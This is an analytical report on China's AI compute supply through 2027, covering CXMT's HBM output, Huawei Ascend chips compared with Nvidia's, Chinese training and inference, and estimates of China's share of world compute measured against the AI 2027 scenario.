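CXMT's HBM3 probably did not reach mass production in 2026. Tsai, in *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*, cites Korean reports of delays. Wang and colleagues think CXMT may skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E. Tom's Hardware reports in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* that CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers, including T-Head and Cambricon. In October, CXMT expected limited production to begin within two months. In November, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could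 yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's deliveries in 2026 therefore probably consisted of samples and small batches, though it hasn't disclosed a number.

### From wafers to stacks to chips

At SK Hynix's density, a 2 GB HBM3 die takes up about 100 mm². A wafer holds about 640 of these, enough for 80 eight-layer stacks. With an overall yield of 25%, each wafer produces 20 working stacks, which hold 320 GB in total.

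Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month until the end of 2025 and then increased steadily towards 30,000, it started about 110,000 in that period. Those wafers would yield 2.2 million memory stacks, or about 35 million GB.

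Patel and colleagues forecast almost the same number, about 2 million stacks, and said this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. But at eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips before packaging losses. With a 70% packaging yield, Huawei would finish only 175,000.

Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote the smuggling study for the Center for a New American Security, estimates about 7 million stacks for 2026, enough for about 590,000 910Cs at that packaging yield. At 20 working stacks per wafer, CXMT would need to use about 30,000 wafers a month all year to make that many. The gap between the two estimates is about the same as the gap between producing at the December rate all year and increasing production gradually with a five-month delay. A higher yield could also explain part of the gap. The reports from late 2026 fit the lower estimate much better,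 and even 2 million may be too high.

The disagreement matters little for China's total compute in 2026. At 0.8 H100e per 910C, the two estimates imply 470,000 and 140,000 H100e. The difference is about 1% of the compute the world adds in 2026, if the global stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e.

The same calculation is strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, in which Huawei adds 2 million 910Cs between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Those chips would contain 16 million stacks, and Huawei would need 20 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. All Chinese companies together had obtained only 13 million from abroad, and Huawei had already used some of those by mid-2025. Dean's forecast could not show this problem because it models HBM as a limit on world production but not on China's.

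### How much will Huawei make compared with Nvidia?

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 is a little under 4% of that. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%. The table also shows how much Huawei could make with different supplies of memory. The row with equal amounts of Chinese and smuggled HBM was calculated by proportion from Epoch AI's other figures.

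| Year | Memory available to Huawei | Huawei's output, H100e | Relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | 1% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM and as much again smuggled | About 2 million | 2% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM and ten times as much smuggled | 11 million | 11% |

Epoch AI considers the last case implausible. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, and Chinese buyers would probably have to pay much more.

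For its 2028 forecast, Epoch AI takes its wafer numbers for CXMT from SemiAnalysis, which expects 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production at XMC, whose HBM line has been under construction since 2024.

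China's memory supply improves a great deal in this forecast. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. The gap in compute narrows much less because Nvidia's chips improve too. They do 2.7 times as much computation per GB of memory as Huawei's in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028.

The "1%" also excludes chips with slower memory, which supply over 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026. Huawei's published plans include no more of these chips after the 950PR, but it could change those plans if the shortage continues. The forecast is therefore better evidence about Chinese HBM than about Huawei's potential chip sales.

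Huawei's output in 2027 depends mainly on whether CXMT can replace the stockpile. On SemiAnalysis's wafer numbers, CXMT would start about 385,000 HBM wafers in time for that year's chips. If the yield stayed at 25%, and under Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share, XMC and packaging, those wafers would be enough for about 800,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT, or 400,000 H100e. That is 280,000 more than Chinese HBM provides in 2026, but losing the stockpile removes 340,000. Huawei's output would therefore fall slightly unless yields improved, smuggling increased or it made more chips with slower memory. If CXMT's yield rose to 35%, output would grow instead.

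### Could Chinese HBM catch up by 2028?

Some analysts are much more optimistic. *Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay by the technology research firm Futurum, predicts that CXMT will make memory comparable to HBM4, the current leading generation, by 2028, and that US export controls will stop limiting Chinese AI at about the same time. Its main evidence is that CXMT's quarterly revenue grew from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion in late 2025.

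That growth is weak evidence about HBM, because Wang and colleagues find that about 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory. Much of the increase came from higher prices, which rose 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and another 68% in the fourth, or 2.7-fold in six months. Futurum describes CXMT as already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but Reuters' sources describe samples, low yields and performance closer to HBM3.

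The technical case for catching up is stronger. ChinaTalk finds that CXMT's current DRAM process is good enough for HBM3. The American manufacturer Micron developed two further generations of DRAM without EUV lithography, so CXMT could probably do the same. ChinaTalk expects the lack of EUV to become a serious obstacle only at HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. CXMT also has plenty of money, having made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It aims to mass-produce twelve-layer HBM by 2027, according to DigiTimes' *CXMT targets 12-layer HBM production by 2027, closing gap with Korea*.

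Taller stacks would make CXMT's yield problem worse. If 70% of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly, each bond succeeds about 96% of the time, and only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, CXMT's competitors SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024 and now make HBM4. The article's sources put CXMT three to five years behind.

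To make more AI chips, China needs large quantities of usable HBM, but it doesn't need the newest generation. Even HBM3 would be fast enough for the Ascend 950DT. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. If its yield were still 25% to 40% while everyone else's was 70%, CXMT would make about 5% to 7% of the world's usable HBM, which would be a large improvement for Huawei but still far from parity.

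CXMT could beat these forecasts by converting far more of its ordinary production. At current yields, 150,000 wafers a month would give about 36 million stacks a year, enough for 3.6 million 910Cs. CXMT will have capacity for more than twice that many wafers by the end of 2026. But to convert them, it would have to give up a large part of its most profitable business and install equipment to form the vertical connections and stack the dies. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese toolmakers can already supply machines to etch those connections. Beijing could therefore order a faster conversion, but a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip, so only wafers started by about July 2027 could add to that year's output.

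## How do Chinese AI chips compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is therefore about four years behind in arithmetic speed, compared with three years in *AI 2027*. It is closer to three years behind in memory. The gap is smallest when chips answer users' questions and largest when thousands of them train a model together.

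### The chips on paper

Most of the older specifications in this table come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and the newer ones come from Epoch AI and Shilov. Speeds are in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. The Ascend entries from 2027 onwards are Huawei's plans.

| Chip | Date | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip power |
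|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | – | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19 to 22 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.75 to 0.8 | Integers only | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 700 W |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – |
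| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | – | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | – | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | – | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | – | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | – |

Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high as these, but they apply only when the chip can skip half of the calculations. Shilov uses such a figure for the H200, 4 petaflops at 8 bits, so the Ascend 960DT appears half as fast in his comparison. The two chips would be about equal on ordinary calculations.

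### Why can the 950 rate below the 910C?

An Ascend 950 counts as 0.5 H100e and an Ascend 910C as nearly 0.8, mainly because analysts convert them differently. Epoch AI compares the 950 with the H100 at 8 bits but compares the 910C at 16 bits, because the 910C lacks the 8-bit floating-point format developers use for training. If both chips did the same 8-bit floating-point work, the 950 would be slightly faster, at 1 petaflop compared with 0.75 to 0.8 for the 910C.

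The 910C's higher rating is easier to defend for inference. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs by converting the models to 8-bit integers, which the chip can handle.

Some of the drop is real, because the 950's smaller dies give it only 60% of the 910C's processor area and about 65% of its rated speed. Huawei also used some of that area for circuits that make the chip easier to program. McGuire suggested that the lower rating could mean Chinese factories were struggling to produce powerful chips, and the smaller dies are consistent with that.

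The 950 is a clearer improvement for developers who can use 4-bit numbers. At that precision it reaches 2 petaflops, at least 2.5 times the 910C's 16-bit speed.

### Where the 17.5-fold gap comes from

Epoch AI puts the performance gap between the best Nvidia and Huawei chips at about 7-fold in 2026 and expects it to reach roughly 17.5-fold in 2027. The 2026 figure is the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's B300 (13.5 petaflops) divided by that of Huawei's 950 (2 petaflops). The 2027 figure matches the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin (35 petaflops) divided by that of the 950, and the two chips' 8-bit speeds give the same ratio. McGuire had estimated a similar 17-fold gap for late 2027, based on the two companies' 2025 plans.

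Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. Rubin's advantage over that chip is about 9-fold at either 8 or 4 bits. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* forecast a 26-fold gap between the chips of 2027, which now looks much too high. Huawei's chip is due sooner, and Nvidia's densest systems using Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, have slipped to 2028, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. The 17.5-fold figure still applies to the 950s that Huawei has already sold.

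### Is the lag three years?

One way to measure the lag is to find the Nvidia chip that each Ascend roughly matches and compare their dates:

| Measure | Ascend chip | Comparable Nvidia chip | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 950DT, late 2026 | H200, late 2023 | 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 950DT, late 2026 | Between the H100 (2022) and H200 (late 2023) | 3 to 4 years |
| 8-bit speed | 960DT, early 2027 | H100, 2022 | Over 4 years |
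| 4-bit speed | 970, late 2028 | B300, late 2025 | 3 years |

A three-year lag was a fair estimate when Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it in April 2025. Huawei's leading chip that year, the 910C, had about 80% of the H100's 16-bit speed and almost the same memory bandwidth. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the 910B and 910C about four years behind. By mid-2026, the period the scenario describes, four years was the more accurate estimate for arithmetic speed. Huawei's newest chip on sale, the 950PR, had half the H100's speed and half its bandwidth.

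Huawei's lag behind Nvidia probably won't grow much in years. Epoch AI expects it to remain three to four years until at least 2030. But the ratio between their chips' speeds can still grow because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than before. Nvidia's best 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold in the three years from the H100 to the B300, then 3.5-fold in about one year from the B300 to Rubin. Huawei plans to roughly double its chips' speed with each generation. In 2029, its Ascend 980 would still have less than half of Rubin's 8-bit speed.

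Huawei could catch up fastest in memory. If the 960DT arrives on time, it will match the B300's memory capacity a little over a year after that chip came out. It would also slightly exceed the bandwidth of the B200, which came out in late 2024. But Huawei would need memory in large quantities that Chinese suppliers can't yet produce, so its plans are weaker evidence that it will catch up than they appear.

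### Joining many weak chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many chips that constantly exchange data. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips with very fast connections between them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in the same way. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes the tradeoff as using five times as many chips, each with a third of the performance of a Blackwell.

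Their ratios and the chips' specifications give this comparison. The CloudMatrix's power draw comes from Cunningham's estimate of 23 megawatts for 42 systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | About 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 580 TB/s | 2.1 |
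| Power | About 550 kW | About 135 kW | 4.1 |

A CloudMatrix fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold the switches that route data between the chips. Copper wires can't carry such fast signals that far, so the system uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022, but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

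The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Huawei needs about twice the wafer and memory area to match Nvidia, and the specifications roughly support this. If each Blackwell chip has about 1,700 mm² of processor silicon, a CloudMatrix has 4.2 times as much silicon as Nvidia's rack, which works out to 2.5 times as much for the same speed or twice as much for the same bandwidth. It also needs 2.2 times as much memory for the same speed and 1.7 times as much for the same bandwidth.

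A CloudMatrix joins 384 chips into one machine with about 300 H100e of compute, the same total the chips would have separately. This helps Chinese companies run large models but does not increase their share of world compute.

Huawei is now taking this approach further. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, or about 4,100 H100e, and a version due in late 2027 will connect 15,488 next-generation chips. At this size, Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other. The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group, and eight groups in total, so data between distant chips has to cross shared links that may be congested.

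This works best for "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many separate parts and use only a few of them for each token. The parts can sit on different chips, provided the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap with Nvidia, but sees too little evidence from commercial use to assume it would close the gap entirely.

### When does cheap electricity help?

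A CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much power per unit of computation as Nvidia's rack. Patel and colleagues don't consider this a serious obstacle in China, which since 2011 has added electricity capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports electricity prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. In Horinger, a data-centre district in Inner Mongolia, operators pay about $50, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

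At $50 per megawatt-hour, a CloudMatrix running all year uses about $240,000 of electricity. Nvidia racks with the same total speed would use about $96,000. The difference is less than $400 a year per Ascend chip, while Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000. Even if electricity cost three times as much, the difference would be small compared with the price of the chip. The availability of power matters more than its price, and Chinese data centres can usually get enough.

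Cheap electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, however. Efficiency also matters when a site's power supply is fixed. Ascends use 2.5 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's chips, so a site filled with them provides only 40% as much compute. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. If that is even roughly right, the Ascends' disadvantage will grow.

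The 950DT may be more efficient than the 910C for inference. Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, and a third as much as the 910C. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects a building that would need about 1.8 kilowatts of computing power supply for each 950DT. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's rack draws about 1.9 kilowatts, and Cunningham estimates that the GB300 runs inference about three times as fast as the 950DT. Those figures imply that the 950DT would use nearly three times as much energy per token as the GB300, so his claim of parity needs to be tested by measurement before anyone relies on it.

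### Training models on Ascend

Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has improved since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about 12 years younger. Blablová and Rahman report complaints that CANN has bugs, crashes often and lacks good documentation. They also report that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their code.

Software can waste much of a chip's rated speed. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance, according to McGuire, although its specifications imply nearly 80%. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia. Huawei's engineers had worked with the company in person and still could not complete a training run, Epoch AI reports.

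Other companies have had more success. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. But Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, whose training documents mention Ascend. Many developers don't disclose their hardware, so others could have used Ascend too.

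The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large training run comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026, it said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates the work from a standard rule:

training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. By the rule, training took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an 80 GB Nvidia H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B. Cunningham calculates that the run took about 33 days, assuming the chips did useful work at 30% of their rated speed and allowing for interruptions.

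Meituan's account is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it, and Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed. LongCat is also well below the leading models. If the chips were 910Bs, 50,000 of them would be equivalent to only about 19,000 H100s.

Newer Chinese chips could complete a frontier-scale training run, but slowly. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. In his model, a GB300 trains eight to ten times as fast as a 950DT, although its rated 8-bit speed is only about five times as high. He attributes the additional gap to communication delays, failures and recovery time.

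The final training run may also use only a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. Cunningham thinks a largely Chinese programme of this kind would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. That is up to a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### How much Chinese inference runs on Chinese chips?

Ascend chips compare better at inference, where memory often matters more than arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the work of only about three 950DTs. By mid-2025, ByteDance and Tencent had said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

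No national figure for 2026 seems to exist. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that Chinese chips could handle much of the inference, since they total about 900,000 H100e and inference needs about 430,000 H100e installed. But H20s also suit inference well, and rated capacity is weak evidence of where companies run their models.

The most detailed example is DeepSeek, though it comes from an unverified transcript of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, speaking to investors in July 2026. He reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham estimates that these could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only the larger V4 Pro. He puts demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chatbot. DeepSeek could therefore run most of its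 paid services on Huawei's Ascend chips, but these estimates don't establish that it does.

DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Neither company has confirmed this. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use them only for inference at first, although Huawei designed the chip for both training and inference. The order would take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects in 2026.

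### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger is the largest Ascend site that outsiders have studied closely. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s and had cost $6.4 billion. Its computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts.

| Date | Buildings running | H100e | Computing power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
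| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on each building, then estimated roughly how much power the chips can use from how much heat the equipment can remove. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, this gave 286 megawatts for the first four buildings at full capacity, close to the 304 megawatts of the campus's electrical substation. The table lists 216 megawatts because official figures suggest that operators in the district fill only about 76% of their racks.

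The type of chip is harder to identify from satellite images, so Epoch AI infers about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. The power estimate is therefore firmer than the compute estimate. Neither measures how much of the chips' capacity is used, but ABC Color cites an estimate by Tencent that average GPU utilisation in Chinese data centres is below 30%.

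Epoch AI reports that Horinger has only 7% of the estimated computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That puts Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million H100e, equal to more than 60% of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, could reach 151,000 H100e by December 2027, about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity. In *AI 2027*, China's national zone at Tianwan has 2 million H100e by February 2027, about 20 times what Epoch AI expects Horinger to have in December 2026.

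## Can China keep about 12% of world AI compute through 2027?

China probably can't keep about 12% of world AI compute through 2027. The chips inside China should make up 7% to 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 and about 5% at the end of 2027. China could keep 12% only if chips rented abroad count towards its share and if smuggling and renting both grow as fast as the world's compute. These projections are rough calculations from published estimates of each source of supply, not published forecasts.

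### How much China would need

The world's stock of AI compute is growing somewhat faster than Dean expected. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the world will add about 30 million H100e in 2026 and 75 million in 2027.

| H100e | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, Dean's forecast | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| 12% to 13% of that | 2.2 to 2.3 million | 4.8 to 5.2 million | 12 to 13 million |
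| World stock, growing 2.5-fold a year | 20 million | 50 million | 125 million |
| 12% to 13% of that | 2.4 to 2.6 million | 6 to 6.5 million | 15 to 16 million |

The estimates of 50 million and 125 million H100e may be slightly low. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a newsletter article by Epoch AI (2026), estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, growing by about 13 million H100e. If additions then grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. If Nvidia still makes two-thirds of the world's AI compute, its expected output of 23 million H100e in 2026 also implies additions of about 35 million that year.

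Growth could slow in 2027. Epoch AI sees some signs that it has already slowed, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than all the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

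China had about 1.9 million H100e at home at that point. To hold 12% of world AI compute at the end of 2026, it would have to add 4.1 million within the year, or 2.9 million if world compute had grown only as fast as Dean expected.

### What China is acquiring in 2026

Grunewald estimates that China will acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, counting production, imports and smuggling. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 0.8 million H100e. His 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300s converts to about 0.4 to 1.5 million H100e, so even the top of the range is about half of the 2.9 million.

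The Chinese memory production he estimates separately would be enough for about 470,000 H100e of Ascend chips, so roughly 330,000 of the 0.8 million H100e would have to come from imports and smuggling. Fewer than 100,000 H200s have probably reached mainland China, so smugglers would have to supply at least 230,000 H100e, about half of what Epoch AI estimates they supplied in 2025.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests a higher total, with a different mix:

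| Source of new compute in 2026 | Implied by Grunewald's estimates | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 470,000 | 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | Under 100,000 | Under 100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | At least 230,000 | 480,000 to 700,000 |
| Total, H100e | 0.8 million | 1.7 to 1.9 million |

Chinese-designed chips account for most of the difference. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei alone, more than Grunewald's median for the whole country. Over 80% of Huawei's compute comes from chips with slower memory or stockpiled foreign memory, which an estimate based on new Chinese HBM would not include. The other 200,000 H100e would come from Huawei's Chinese competitors, assuming they sell about as much as they had sold in total by the end of 2025.

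Huawei's forecast for its AI chip revenue roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate that the company's output, measured in H100e, is growing 66%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expects this revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. But Huawei has also raised its prices, so its output may be growing less than its revenue.

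The smuggling figures are weaker because nobody has published an estimate for 2026. The low figure assumes that smugglers brought in as much compute as in 2025, and the high figure assumes that they brought in the same number of chips, all of them Blackwells.

Even the higher total of 1.9 million H100e is only about 6% of the compute the world adds in 2026, and Grunewald's median is under 3%. China holds 9.5% of the existing stock, so it loses share under either estimate.

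### Three paths to the end of 2027

The next table extends these figures under three sets of assumptions, in millions of H100e:

| | Chinese memory only | Foreign memory and H200s | Heavy smuggling and renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside China, end of 2025** | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other Chinese designers, 2026 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Legal imports, 2026 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
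| Smuggled chips, 2026 | – | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| **Inside China, end of 2026** | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Share of 50 million | 5.0% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Share including rented chips | 7.0% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Huawei, 2027 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other Chinese designers, 2027 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Legal imports, 2027 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled chips, 2027 | – | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| **Inside China, end of 2027** | 3.5 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
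| Share of 125 million | 2.8% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Share including rented chips | 3.6% | 6.3% | 12.8% |

"Chinese memory only" is a lower bound that counts only new chips China can make with its own memory, including Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory. In 2027, CXMT's memory supports about 0.4 million H100e of Huawei chips, and Huawei makes as many slower-memory chips as in 2026. The true figure for 2026 must be higher, because smugglers certainly brought in some chips that year and Huawei certainly used some foreign memory.

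"Foreign memory and H200s" assumes that smugglers move 280,000 Blackwells a year and that Huawei obtains as much foreign HBM as Chinese HBM in 2027. It also assumes that China receives the rest of the 880,000 chips that Washington had approved by May 2026, plus some of the desktop cards that its internet companies have ordered. That is generous, since Beijing has kept most of the H200s out and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Without the H200s and the extra memory, China would end 2027 with 5.7 million H100e, or 4.6% of world AI compute.

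In both of these cases, Chinese companies keep renting about 1 million H100e abroad. That adds 2 percentage points to China's share at the end of 2026 but only 0.8 points at the end of 2027, because the world's stock is much larger by then.

Under "heavy smuggling and renting", smuggled chips stay at 4% of the world's new compute and rented chips at 5% of the world's total stock. China then keeps slightly more than 12% of world compute, including the rented chips. Counting only chips in China, its share falls below 8%.

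Smuggling 3 million H100e into China in 2027 would take 1.2 million Blackwells, over four times as many chips as smugglers moved in 2025. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, they would cost $48 billion before any markup. But it would take only about 340,000 Rubins, because each is worth nearly nine H100e. If smugglers could get Rubins in quantity, they could bring in far more compute than in 2025 without moving many more chips. They probably can't in 2027, when Rubins will be new, scarce and mostly sold in large racks that need Nvidia's support.

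Renting over 6 million H100e looks harder still. The November 2026 rule requires licences for nearly all such rentals outside the United States. Chinese companies also have to outbid American ones for the same chips. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100e at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

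China's own factories could produce more than the table assumes. If CXMT moved 150,000 wafers a month to HBM from January 2027, Huawei could finish perhaps 1.7 million more H100e that year, which would add about 1.4 percentage points to China's share. This assumes that SMIC supplies the processor dies and that CXMT can install the equipment at once.

These results don't depend much on the exact world total. With Dean's total of 100 million H100e, China's share under "foreign memory and H200s" would be 6.9% instead of 5.5%. China's 6.9 million H100e would be 12% only if the world's stock were 58 million at the end of 2027, which would require growth to almost stop after 2026.

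China is somewhat better placed for running models than the shares above suggest, because its chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM supply 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% of the arithmetic speed. Both bandwidth figures are still far below 12%.

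### Did the forecast give China too little or too much?

The first critics of Dean's forecast thought it gave China too little compute. Some readers complained that its section on production covered TSMC and SK Hynix in detail but almost ignored Chinese manufacturers. Huawei's announcement of the CloudMatrix 384, a week after *AI 2027* came out, seemed to support their complaint. One reader calculated that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, with about as much computing power as 350,000 Blackwells, but added that the parts were imported and that China could not yet replace them.

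Dean replied that he had included Chinese production in his estimate of China's share of world compute. He said the CloudMatrix did not change the conclusion because it delivered about half as much compute per dollar as American companies could get, and those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese companies.

His reply points to a share below 12%. If all Chinese companies paid twice as much as American companies for the same compute and spent a fifth to a quarter as much in total, China would buy 10% to 12.5% as much compute as the United States. If other countries got 10% of new chips, China would get 8% to 10% of the total. The cost penalty is less than double for smuggled and imported Nvidia chips, so 12% was still defensible in 2025.

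The readers were right that the forecast needed a model of Chinese production, but such a model would probably have lowered the figure by accounting for how little memory Huawei could get. Huawei became the largest source of new compute inside China, as in the scenario, but China's share of the world's AI compute still fell.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The 12% figure is for mid-2026, after the period those grades cover. The clearest sign of the group's later view comes second-hand from Europe 2031's compute forecast, which puts China at about 15% of world compute by 2031, "in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project".

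That 15% measures compute in gigawatts. China's share by power is now a little over twice its share by speed, measured in H100e. If that ratio stayed the same, 15% by power would be about 7% by speed, so the newer figure doesn't confirm the scenario's 12%, which is a share by speed.

### One country against one company

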